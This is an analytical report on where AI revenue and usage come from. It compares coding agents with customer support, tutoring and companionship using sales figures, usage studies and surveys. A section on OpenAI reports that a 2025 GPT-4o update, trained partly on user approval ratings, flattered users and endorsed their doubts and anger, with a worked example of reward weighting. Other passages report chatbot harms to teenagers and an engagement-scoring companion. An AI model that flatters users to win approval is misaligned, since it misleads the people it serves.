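Sierra and Decagon, start-ups that sell AI agents for customer support, are doing best in the $2.7 billion customer success market, according to SaaStr. Sierra announced in November 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annual revenue. In December 2025, Salesforce, which sells customer management software, reported about $540 million in annual revenue from its Agentforce agents, though these also do other work. Both revenue figures are now a year old, and the market has grown about fourfold since.

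Much of this money pays for processing. Intercom, another seller of support software, charged 99 cents in 2025 for each conversation its agent Fin resolved. A support worker who earns $43,000 a year and handles 40 conversations a day over 250 days costs $4.30 per conversation, so a company has good reason to pay 99 cents for the same result. But the charge doesn't depend on how the caller feels afterwards, so the seller gains from kindness only if it helps resolve the conversation or keeps the client from switching suppliers.

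Spending on healthcare AI probably also goes largely to paperwork. Sacra describes Anthropic's opportunities in healthcare as tasks such as getting an insurer's approval before treatment and appealing rejected claims. This is agentic work that combines reading documents with using existing computer systems, so the $3.7 billion for healthcare applications can't count as spending on AI that comforts patients or talks them through a diagnosis. Products for sales departments are similarly mixed, since finding likely buyers and updating their records takes no conversation.

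Voice products are closer to interpersonal work, but their revenue also comes from many other uses. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech, reported revenue of about $330 million a year at the end of 2025. Its customers use the voices for audiobooks, dubbing and answering phones. According to Sacra, OpenAI says 250 million people a week use dictation or spoken conversation in ChatGPT, but dictating an email doesn't draw on the model's social skills. Most of these users also pay nothing extra for voice.

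Tutoring is more clearly interpersonal, and it is cheap. Khan Academy, an educational charity, has charged families $4 a month for its AI tutor, Khanmigo. A million families at that price would bring in $48 million a year, about as much as 2,700 of the heaviest Claude Code users. A charity may charge less than families would pay, so the price is better evidence of how little AI tutors currently bring in than of how much parents value them.

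People who use companion apps pay for the relationship itself. In August 2025, the research company Appfigures estimated that these apps would take in about $120 million through the main app stores that year. Businesses were spending roughly $4.4 billion a year on AI for coding at the time, nearly 40 times as much. The Appfigures estimate leaves out people who use ChatGPT or another general chatbot as a companion, and they may well outnumber the customers of the specialised apps.

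Advertising could pay for conversations with people who won't subscribe, but some conversations earn more than others. OpenAI shows advertisements when a product is relevant to what the user is discussing, so helping someone choose a tent can earn money. It blocks advertisements near sensitive subjects, including health and mental health. This protects users, but it also means a long conversation about depression earns OpenAI nothing from advertisers.

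Total spending on interpersonal skills is hard to estimate because customers also use general chatbots for other work. Customer success, sales and healthcare applications bring in $7.8 billion a year, about 10 percent of the application market, but much of that pays for processing rather than interpersonal help. Businesses spend another $25 billion on chatbots and office assistants. An employee might use the same licence to summarise a contract and to rehearse a difficult conversation. If interpersonal help made up a third of the value of those licences, it would add $8.3 billion, more than the three application categories together. Spending on coding would still be about twice as large as these two amounts combined.

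The same uncertainty applies to consumers, because billing records don't show why people subscribe. If a tenth of ChatGPT subscribers paid mainly for companionship or emotional support, OpenAI would be earning a couple of billion dollars a year from them, many times the revenue of the companion apps.

### Sales after a better model

Low spending on interpersonal AI could mean that few people want it, or that the products aren't good enough yet. Recent changes in the two companies' sales suggest that quality matters a lot. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by nearly 50 percent in the third, when it released GPT-5.6. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes a *Financial Times* report that the July launch had jolted sales after a sluggish start to the year.

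By contrast, Anthropic's growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to the competition, and mentions a possible seasonal dip. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts had lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Customers' switching between suppliers shows that the better coding agent wins sales, but not whether the whole market would have grown as much without better agents.

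You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI grew from about $30 billion a year to $105 billion a year in the first eight months of 2026. One explanation they consider is that coding agents became good enough to be widely useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Companies had employed expensive programmers for decades and already wanted cheaper software, but a product that could satisfy that demand was new.

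If this explanation is right, coding leads in revenue partly because it was the first work AI did well enough to sell. An AI tutor that reliably taught children to read might produce a similar jump in revenue, but we can't tell from today's spending on tutors. Such a jump might also fade. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, and its quarterly results were running nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

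Revenue from a capability gives developers a reason to keep improving it. A company that earns billions from coding agents can lose that revenue to a rival within months if its next model is worse at coding, but it faces no such immediate loss if the model is no better at teaching.

### AI revenue and the wage bill

Wages show roughly how much people already pay for work that AI might one day do or assist. The table multiplies the number of American workers by their average pay, using rounded 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column repeats the closest category from Menlo Ventures' estimates.

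| Work | Workers | Average pay | Wage bill | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 1.7 million | $138,000 | $230 billion | $34.0 billion |
| Customer service | 2.9 million | $43,000 | $120 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Nursing and home care | 6.9 million | $61,000 | $420 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Teaching, training and libraries | 8.7 million | $66,000 | $570 billion | — |
| Sales | 13.4 million | $53,000 | $700 billion | $1.4 billion |

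Worldwide spending on coding AI equals about 15 percent of American software developers' wages. The figure is about 2 percent for customer service, under 1 percent for nursing and home care, and 0.2 percent for sales. All these percentages are too high, because they compare worldwide spending with American wages. The spending and wage categories also don't match exactly, but the gap between software and the rest is far too wide for these mismatches to explain.

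Care, teaching, sales and support together have a wage bill of about $1.8 trillion, nearly eight times that of software development. If AI companies collected 15 percent of it, roughly the share they collect in software, they would earn about $270 billion a year. Much of this work is physical and beyond a language model, such as giving injections, helping people bathe at home or staffing a till. Even so, the service market would be larger than today's coding market if an eighth of all the work in these fields became as open to AI as software development is now.

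An AI company choosing what to automate would also consider hourly wages. A full-time software developer on the average salary earns about $66 an hour, and a home carer earns about $16. The company could therefore charge about four times as much for saving an hour of programming as for saving an hour of home care. This price effect favours software, even though the market-size effect favours services.

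Wages measure the value of work, but AI companies can't simply take over the money businesses spend on them. According to SaaStr, businesses told Menlo Ventures that 55 percent of their additional AI spending was new money, 22 percent came from software budgets, and the remaining 23 percent came from labour and all other budgets. Anthropic tells investors that knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion of economic value a year, but Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that this is not the same as the revenue available to companies that sell models.

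The source of the money could matter more for care and teaching than for software. A company that expects an AI agent to increase its sales can often find new money for it. A public school that wants an AI tutor usually has to wait for a larger budget or cut something else, even if the tutor would be worth more to pupils than it costs.

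## What people use AI for, and what they say they want

Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it, so sales figures are a poor guide to what they want. Usage studies include these users, and programming looks much less important among them than in company accounts. They mostly ask for advice, information and help with writing.

### What people ask ChatGPT

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. The team, from OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, never read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. To check the method, the team compared the model's labels with human labels on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

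The table shows some of the results. The last column multiplies each share by the 2.6 billion messages that consumers sent each day in June 2025, so its figures are approximate.

| Use | Share of messages | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 268 million |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 223 million |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 110 million |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 50 million |
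| Games and role play | 0.4% | 11 million |

Companionship has no category of its own. It could appear under personal reflection, role play, or greetings and chitchat, and a lonely person looking for company might talk mostly about something else, such as cooking. The sample leaves out under-18s, who probably use ChatGPT more for schoolwork and role play than adults do. It also leaves out deleted conversations, and people may be more likely to delete an intimate conversation than one about a recipe.

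Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a well-known 2025 ranking by the writer Marc Zao-Sanders, which put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. He collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles. Chatterji and colleagues think this produced an unrepresentative sample, which seems likely, because few people post about routine uses such as shortening an email.

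Tutoring is the largest use in the table, but only part of it depends on interpersonal skill. A pupil who asks why the seasons change may need only a correct explanation. Noticing that a pupil is about to give up takes interpersonal skill, but the study doesn't measure how often this matters.

OpenAI has since extended the data to September 2026, with a sample of a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found that practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions, rose slightly to 28.1 percent of messages. Technical help, which covers programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 13.5 to 4.6 percent. Work-related messages fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the 2025 series because OpenAI also revised the earlier months.

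The fall in technical help doesn't mean that people lost interest in AI for coding. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, and acknowledges that it probably understates technical use. Programmers have moved to tools that the sample doesn't cover. The number of messages of one type can also rise while their share falls. In the 2025 study, work fell from 47 to 27 percent of messages in a year, while the number of work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

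Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user was trying to get. About 49 percent asked for information or advice, 40 percent asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11 percent expressed a view or feeling without asking for anything. Among work messages, the share asking it to produce something was 56 percent. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely to ask for finished output at work as elsewhere.

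Many people still want advice at work. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions was the most common work activity among American users, at 21.6 percent of work requests. Requests for advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 percent in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7 percent. This looks more like Drexler's picture, in which an executive chooses among options that a system prepares, than Branwen's, in which the system acts. But people who want an AI to act have less reason to use an ordinary chatbot, so the data may miss them.

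### What Claude users take away

Technical work clearly takes a larger share of Claude's use than of ChatGPT's, even without counting Claude Code, Anthropic's main coding product. In the latest edition of its Economic Index, from June, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced, using categories that don't match OpenAI's. The figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. Explanations made up 17 percent of conversations, documents and reports 15 percent, guidance 11 percent, and code and other technical work about a sixth.

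Personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Business letters and slide decks became less common at weekends, while emotional support, medical questions and investment advice became more common. More than 80 percent of the conversations that produced guidance were personal. The index doesn't give a separate share for companionship. In a 2025 study, however, Anthropic found that emotional conversations of all kinds made up 2.9 percent of Claude chats, and that companionship and role play together made up less than half a percent.

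Two companies with quite different customers therefore found that people seldom use a general chatbot mainly for companionship, though each was studying its own products. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that AI companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions, and that the public datasets available to outsiders lean toward casual use. Neither company's figures include apps built for companionship, such as Character.AI and Replika.

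### The spread of agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, and grew fastest among people who weren't mainly using it to develop software. The team used a language model to label each request as software development, other work or personal use, then assigned each user their most common label over 30 days. In a small check against employees' job titles, the labels were right for more than 90 percent of engineers and of sales staff.

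Codex's newer users were few at first, and software work still makes up the largest share of what people ask it to do. Office workers use it to draft documents, analyse spreadsheets and coordinate messages. Their use extends demand for agentic capability beyond programmers but doesn't add much demand for interpersonal skill.

People also began to hand over larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 percent did. A language model estimated these times from a small sample of accounts, and the figures count requests whether or not Codex succeeded. Better models may have created much of this demand, since few people would give an agent a day's work if they expected it to fail.

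OpenAI's own staff use Codex far more than its customers do. They face no usage limits. In June 2026, Codex wrote 99.8 percent of the text they generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with the two products that month as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share rose from about 20 to 75 percent within a month, during a company campaign that included training sessions.

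This demand comes from the developer itself, which learns where its agents fail from its own use as well as from its customers' use. Johnston and colleagues have an interest in the subject, because most of them work for OpenAI and the company's finance chief reviewed the paper.

### People, messages, tokens and dollars

Coding and agents can look like a minor use of AI or the dominant one, depending on the unit of measurement. The figures below cover different groups and dates, so they show the broad contrast but can't be compared precisely.

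| Unit | Group | Share for coding or agents |
|---|---|---|
| People | Individual OpenAI users | Under 1% used Codex in four weeks |
| Tokens written | Individual OpenAI users | 16.5% came from Codex |
| People | OpenAI's business users | 17.3% used Codex in four weeks |
| Tokens written | OpenAI's business users | 63.3% came from Codex |
| Messages | ChatGPT consumers, 2024–25 | 4.2% concerned programming |
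| Tokens | Developers using OpenRouter | 80% came from agents |
| Dollars | Businesses buying AI applications | 44% went to coding |

Fewer than 1 percent of individual users used Codex, but it wrote at least roughly 20 times as much for each of them as ChatGPT wrote for the average user. Among business users, the multiple was about ten.

Averages can hide this concentration. Johnston and colleagues found that the average engineer at a business customer got 26.8 percent of their tokens from Codex. Yet Codex accounted for 88.3 percent of all these engineers' tokens, because a minority used it very heavily.

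The 80 percent figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. Its customers mostly build software on top of those models, so the figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Menlo Ventures reports that agents on OpenRouter process 130.9 trillion tokens a week, about seven times as many as people use directly. Agent use overtook human use on the platform in early February 2026 and has since grown 37-fold, while human use has grown fivefold.

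Tokens are the best of these units for predicting a usage bill, but they are a poor guide to how much people value the result. Anthropic found that a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation, while building an app uses more than three times as many. Token use tends to rise with the wages of the people who usually do a task, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A short answer about whether two medicines are safe together can be very valuable.

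Counting people weights everyone equally, which suits a question about what the public wants, but a developer that charges by the token has more reason to count tokens.

### What workers want to hand over

Usage can show only what people do with existing products. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) at Stanford instead asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which parts of their jobs they wanted AI to take over. The survey covered 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. After talking about their work in a short recorded interview, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do each task if the system could do it completely. The team also asked 52 AI experts how well current systems could do the same tasks.

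Workers gave 46.1 percent of tasks an average rating above 3 for how much they wanted them automated, even after the survey had prompted them to think about losing their jobs and how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason, given in 69 percent of the cases where workers wanted automation, was to free up time for more valuable work. Tax preparers, for instance, were keen to hand over appointment scheduling. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1 percent of tasks.

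Workers who want AI help with a task may still want to take part in it, so the survey also measured how much human involvement they preferred. Its five-level scale ran from the AI doing everything to the task depending on a person throughout. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5 percent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

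Shao and colleagues sorted tasks into four groups, based on whether workers wanted them automated and how experts rated AI's ability to do them. They called a task a "green light" if workers wanted it automated and AI could do it, and a "red light" if AI could do it but workers objected. Tasks that workers wanted automated but AI couldn't yet do were research opportunities. Tasks with little worker demand and little AI capability were a low priority.

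The team then matched these tasks with start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a prominent American investor. About 41 percent of the matches fell in the red-light or low-priority groups, where workers had little wish for automation. The start-ups also concentrated on software development and business analysis, so many tasks that workers wanted to hand over had few companies working on them.

The 41 percent figure is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it first appears. For slightly more than half of all tasks, workers didn't favour automation, so start-ups that picked tasks at random would probably have had more than 41 percent in that group. Start-ups also sell to employers, who may want to automate the tasks their staff would like to keep. The study gives more support to the idea that workers and buyers can want different things than to the idea that start-ups ignored demand.

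The survey's results also suggest that much of what workers want from AI is modestly agentic, such as keeping records and arranging meetings. These workers resemble the nurse who would value help with records more than with patients. But the survey covered only work on computers, so it missed most of the tasks in nursing, home care and childcare.

In Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, and over half hoped to work with AI on something that felt meaningful. When asked what AI would never be able to do, many mentioned judgement, and others mentioned building trust and managing people. The respondents were far from typical workers. About 30 percent had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American employees, and only 12 percent were women.

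### Businesses that buy and people they serve

The person who pays for an interpersonal service is often not the one who receives it. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research company Gartner, 64 percent said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. In a smaller Gartner survey in 2024, 85 percent of 187 customer service leaders planned to explore or test a conversational AI system for customers the following year. Developers sell to these leaders, so customers who dislike AI affect sales only if they complain or leave.

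Business buyers also showed early interest in other kinds of agents. In mid-2025, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed nearly 2,000 people at organisations around the world. It found that 23 percent of organisations were expanding their use of an AI agent somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent were experimenting. Agents were most common in IT and in managing company knowledge. These answers predate the surge in coding agents, and respondents could say they were experimenting without committing to anything.

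The wider public objects to AI in some jobs for reasons that better technology might not remove. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating about 30 percent of them given AI's abilities at the time, and 58 percent if AI outperformed people at lower cost. But for about 12 percent of occupations, including caregivers, therapists and religious leaders, they considered automation morally wrong however well the AI performed.

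For most jobs, stated demand for AI depends heavily on its quality, as the sales of coding agents also suggested. Care and therapy may be exceptions. If the moral objection to AI doing these jobs is firm, a better AI carer wouldn't produce the sudden jump in revenue that a better coding agent did, and developers would have less reason to build one. But people who object to replacing carers may not object to tools that help them, and attitudes may change once people have tried a good product.

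Americans are less hostile to AI in teaching. In a 2025 poll by PDK International, an association of educators, 60 percent supported using AI to tutor students, down from 65 percent a year earlier. Support for letting teachers use it to prepare lessons fell further, from 62 to 49 percent. People worry more about AI's effect on relationships. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5 percent expected it to improve that ability.

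### What people say and what they do

In December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, 79 percent of American adults told Pew that they wouldn't want to use an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. Three years later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a third of about 2,000 British adults had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year, and 4 percent did so daily. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they can't show how many people changed their minds. They do suggest that what people say about a hypothetical chatbot is a poor predictor of how they will use one they already have.

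A gap also appears within a single group of users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang et al., 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters. Only about 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but about half, describing the relationship in their own words, called the chatbot something like a friend, companion or romantic partner. Some may have been embarrassed to choose companionship from a list. Others may have come for entertainment and become attached later.

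Teenagers often try AI companions without preferring them to people. Common Sense Media, an American charity that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025 and found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once. About a third said they used them for social interaction or relationships, but 80 percent of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

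Heavy users also use chatbots for a different mix of things than light users do. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants could talk about anything they liked. Among them, heavier users devoted a larger share of their conversations to small talk, and the difference was larger than for any other topic. People who enjoy chatting may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use makes people want company. But a developer that looks mainly at its heaviest users could overestimate how much the average user wants conversation.

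AI can affect people's social lives even when they use it mainly for practical tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 percent of them. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, spent more time with others and met more people in person. They reported asking people for help with jobs they would otherwise have given to AI. The effect on loneliness was only just statistically significant during the two weeks.

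This experiment makes it harder to separate practical from interpersonal use. A request to fix a spreadsheet counts as technical help, but it may replace a ten-minute conversation with a colleague. The user wanted a working spreadsheet and may not have chosen to give up the conversation. AI can therefore take over some interpersonal work even when no one is paying for interpersonal skill.

People don't always endorse their own use, either. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, over a third of the 2,192 respondents sometimes used AI out of habit when they didn't need it. In the follow-up, 7 percent described asking AI for help instead of another person. Most seemed content, and 69 percent said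 they could easily go a day without AI.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes an Israeli lawyer who uses AI to review contracts but worries about losing the ability to read them unaided. The lawyer's behaviour alone would suggest a satisfied customer. Surveys alone would overstate the resistance of people who disapprove of a product in general but find it useful on a particular day. Behaviour is usually the better guide to what developers will build, because companies can earn money from a habit that the customer regrets.

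### How free users can influence development

People who pay nothing can still influence what developers work on, for example through advertising. OpenAI shows ads only on its free plan and its cheap Go plan. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo (2026) notes that about three quarters of requests on the free plan and 57.6 percent on Go are unrelated to work. An advertising business would therefore depend mainly on personal conversations, which gives OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT good at them, especially those that can lead to a sale.

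Subscriptions turn free use into revenue more slowly. If better tutoring or conversation persuaded one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users to buy an $8 monthly plan, OpenAI would gain about $1.2 billion a year. There may be room to charge more. Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports that Chatterji and colleagues estimated from other research that Americans would want nearly $100 a month to give up AI tools. That figure covers every use of AI, so it doesn't show what people would pay for better tutoring or conversation alone.

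Users can also shape a model without spending anything when a developer trains on their ratings. Free users greatly outnumber subscribers, and people who write more messages have more chances to rate them. If heavy users make proportionally more small talk, it will tend to make up a larger share of ratings than of ordinary users' conversations. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for information or advice got better feedback than other messages. Ratings could therefore pull development toward pleasant, helpful conversation even while most revenue comes from coding.

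The cost of serving free users limits all these incentives, though. When a billion conversations bring in little money, a developer may put its effort into a smaller model that answers them more cheaply, as long as users keep coming back.

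## What AI companies chose to build, and the reasons they gave

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI both sold a chatbot and access to the model behind it. By 2026 Anthropic earned most of its revenue from usage charges, largely paid by businesses, while half of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers. Other companies, such as Character.AI, had built products for friendship and role play. If sales drove these companies' big decisions, the sales should have come first. A decision that came before the sales needs another explanation, such as a forecast of demand, a new technical possibility, or the company's own use for the product.

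### Anthropic and coding

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. A year later, the company announced that Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year. The investment research publisher PitchBook (2026) uses the same figure and argues that Claude Code protects Anthropic from competitors better than any lead on benchmarks.

Before Claude Code earned any revenue, Anthropic already had good evidence that programmers would pay for AI coding tools. In July 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. A month earlier Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which programmers took up quickly, often through other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. By the time Claude Code appeared,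 Anthropic was already earning money by supplying models for such products.

Demand explains the first step less well. When Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the company's sales were a small fraction of the $1 billion a year they reached by the start of 2025, so it was betting on a market it had seen mainly in other companies' results.

Anthropic's engineers also used Claude Code before the company sold it. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, built a prototype in September 2024. According to the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a fifth of the company's engineers used the tool on the day of its internal release that November, and half were using it by the fifth day. Staff then debated whether to sell it or keep it as an advantage over rivals. They would have had little reason to debate this unless the tool was already valuable inside the company.

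In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a commercial reason for preferring business customers. He argued that if a model's biochemistry improved from undergraduate to graduate level, perhaps 1 percent of consumers would care, while a drug company might pay ten times as much. The argument is weaker for teaching, because parents would probably notice if a tutor got better, whereas most consumers can't tell when a model gets better at biochemistry.

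Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credits the company's lead largely to this early focus on businesses, but warns that it could hurt Anthropic if companies cut their AI budgets. As part of this choice, Anthropic left image and video generation to others. In February 2026 it also promised to keep advertisements out of Claude, giving up the main way to earn money from people who chat but never subscribe.

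Cowork, the agent for office tasks that Anthropic released in January 2026, followed demand more closely. The company had noticed people using Claude Code to plan holidays and prepare slides, so it built a version for people who don't program. The work took about a week and a half, and Claude Code wrote most of the code. A company that already has a good coding agent can build another agent quickly, which is a small example of path dependence.

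Rijo reports from Anthropic's share filing that adoption of Cowork "outpaced" that of Claude Code at the same stage, but Anthropic had far more customers when it launched Cowork in January 2026 than when it launched Claude Code in February 2025. In September 2026 the company began merging Cowork with its chat product, so that a user can ask a simple question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation. Anthropic now has a reason to make Claude pleasant to talk to even if nobody pays for conversation, because a chat can lead to work that the company charges for by the token. Anthropic defines these agents by their ability to do complex work with many steps, although the filing's name for them, "Virtual Collaborators", sounds interpersonal.

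### OpenAI between consumers and businesses

OpenAI had a much larger audience of people who just wanted to talk, and in April 2025 it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, too directly on their approval. The updated model praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

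Suppose the main grader gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while 60 percent of users approve of the candid reply and 90 percent approve of the flattering one. If training adds the approval rate to the grader's score at half weight, the candid reply wins by 1.10 to 1.05. At full weight, the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.4. The developer's weighting changes which reply wins, even though users' preferences stay the same.

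OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the measurements looked good, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests that could block a release measured flattery. Demand, in the form of ratings from people who mostly paid nothing, therefore steered this model toward pleasing users at the moment of rating, though a good teacher or counsellor sometimes has to displease people.

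OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and within days the company restored access for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, despite further protests, and explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

The 0.1 percent figure understates the group's commercial importance. By then only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and about 5.6 percent of ChatGPT's users were consumer subscribers, so 0.1 percent of all users would be nearly 2 percent of subscribers. They had to look for the older model in a menu, so they probably cared about it more than most users did. Still, 2 percent of subscribers is a small market for a separate model, particularly one that exposed the company to lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine,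 a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o.

OpenAI's priorities then changed twice in four months. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to prioritize ChatGPT over advertising and planned agents for health and shopping. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", eight months after such signals had helped make GPT-4o worse. In March 2026 the *Journal* reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. That month OpenAI announced the closure of Sora, its video app, and the *Financial Times* reported that it had shelved a plan to allow erotic conversation for adults.

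Each of OpenAI's changes followed a competitor's success in the same market. Google was threatening to draw consumers away from ChatGPT in December, and Anthropic's sales to businesses were growing very fast by March. This is better evidence of demand pull than Anthropic's early bet, because OpenAI moved computing power and attention after it was clear there was money to be made. But Codex was already adding to OpenAI's sales in the first quarter of 2026. The dates are consistent with OpenAI following its customers, its rival, or recent improvements in coding agents.

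### Companies that chose companionship

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI. Shazeer said in 2023 that an AI doctor would take a long time to launch because it must not give false information, whereas an AI friend could launch quickly because making things up was part of the entertainment. Ease of development can therefore favour interpersonal products too. In this case it favoured companionship over medicine because the company thought errors mattered less in a friend, which does not show that the company could train a good one.

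Character.AI attracted about 20 million monthly users but little money. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNBC in 2025 that the company was on course for revenue of $50 million a year, or about $2.50 per monthly user. ChatGPT earns about $21 a year per weekly user. In August 2024 Google had hired back Character.AI's founders, along with some of their researchers, and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. Character.AI said it would rely more on other companies' models and focus on post-training and new products. A leading companion company thus stopped competing to build the most capable models, and its best-known researchers went to work on Google's general-purpose models.

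Character.AI faced legal costs as well as low revenue. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle her case and those of several other families. The settlement sums are private, but at $2.50 per user a year, a $10 million payment would equal a year's revenue from four million users.

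Meta first tried to give its chatbots personality by using celebrities' faces. It launched these chatbots in 2023, then dropped them within a year and let users create their own characters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the demand in a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, claiming that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen. But people who want more friends may not want artificial ones, and Meta's main way to profit from either kind is advertising. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads and posts they see, with exceptions for sensitive subjects such as health and religion.

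In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage. In January 2026 Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a new version.

Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025, initially for subscribers to a $30 monthly plan. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious character with a relationship score that rose when the user made friendly conversation. Such a score gives people a reason to talk for longer, but the company can learn little from it about whether the conversations did them any good. xAI was also pursuing the coding market, and six weeks later it released a fast, cheap model for coding agents.

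In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how their companion products earn money from users' attention and how those products affect children. California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. Regulatory costs reduce the share of a companion's value that its developer can keep. Agents also create liabilities, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but the companies selling them have far more revenue per customer to cover those liabilities.

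Interpersonal skill may still be profitable. These companies mostly sold attachment and entertainment to consumers, many of whom were young or paid nothing. An insurer that paid for measured improvement in patients would reward a different product, but none of these companies built its business on that kind of customer.

### The developer as a customer

Before Anthropic released Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its own software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the figure in its title from the company's share filing, and also reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

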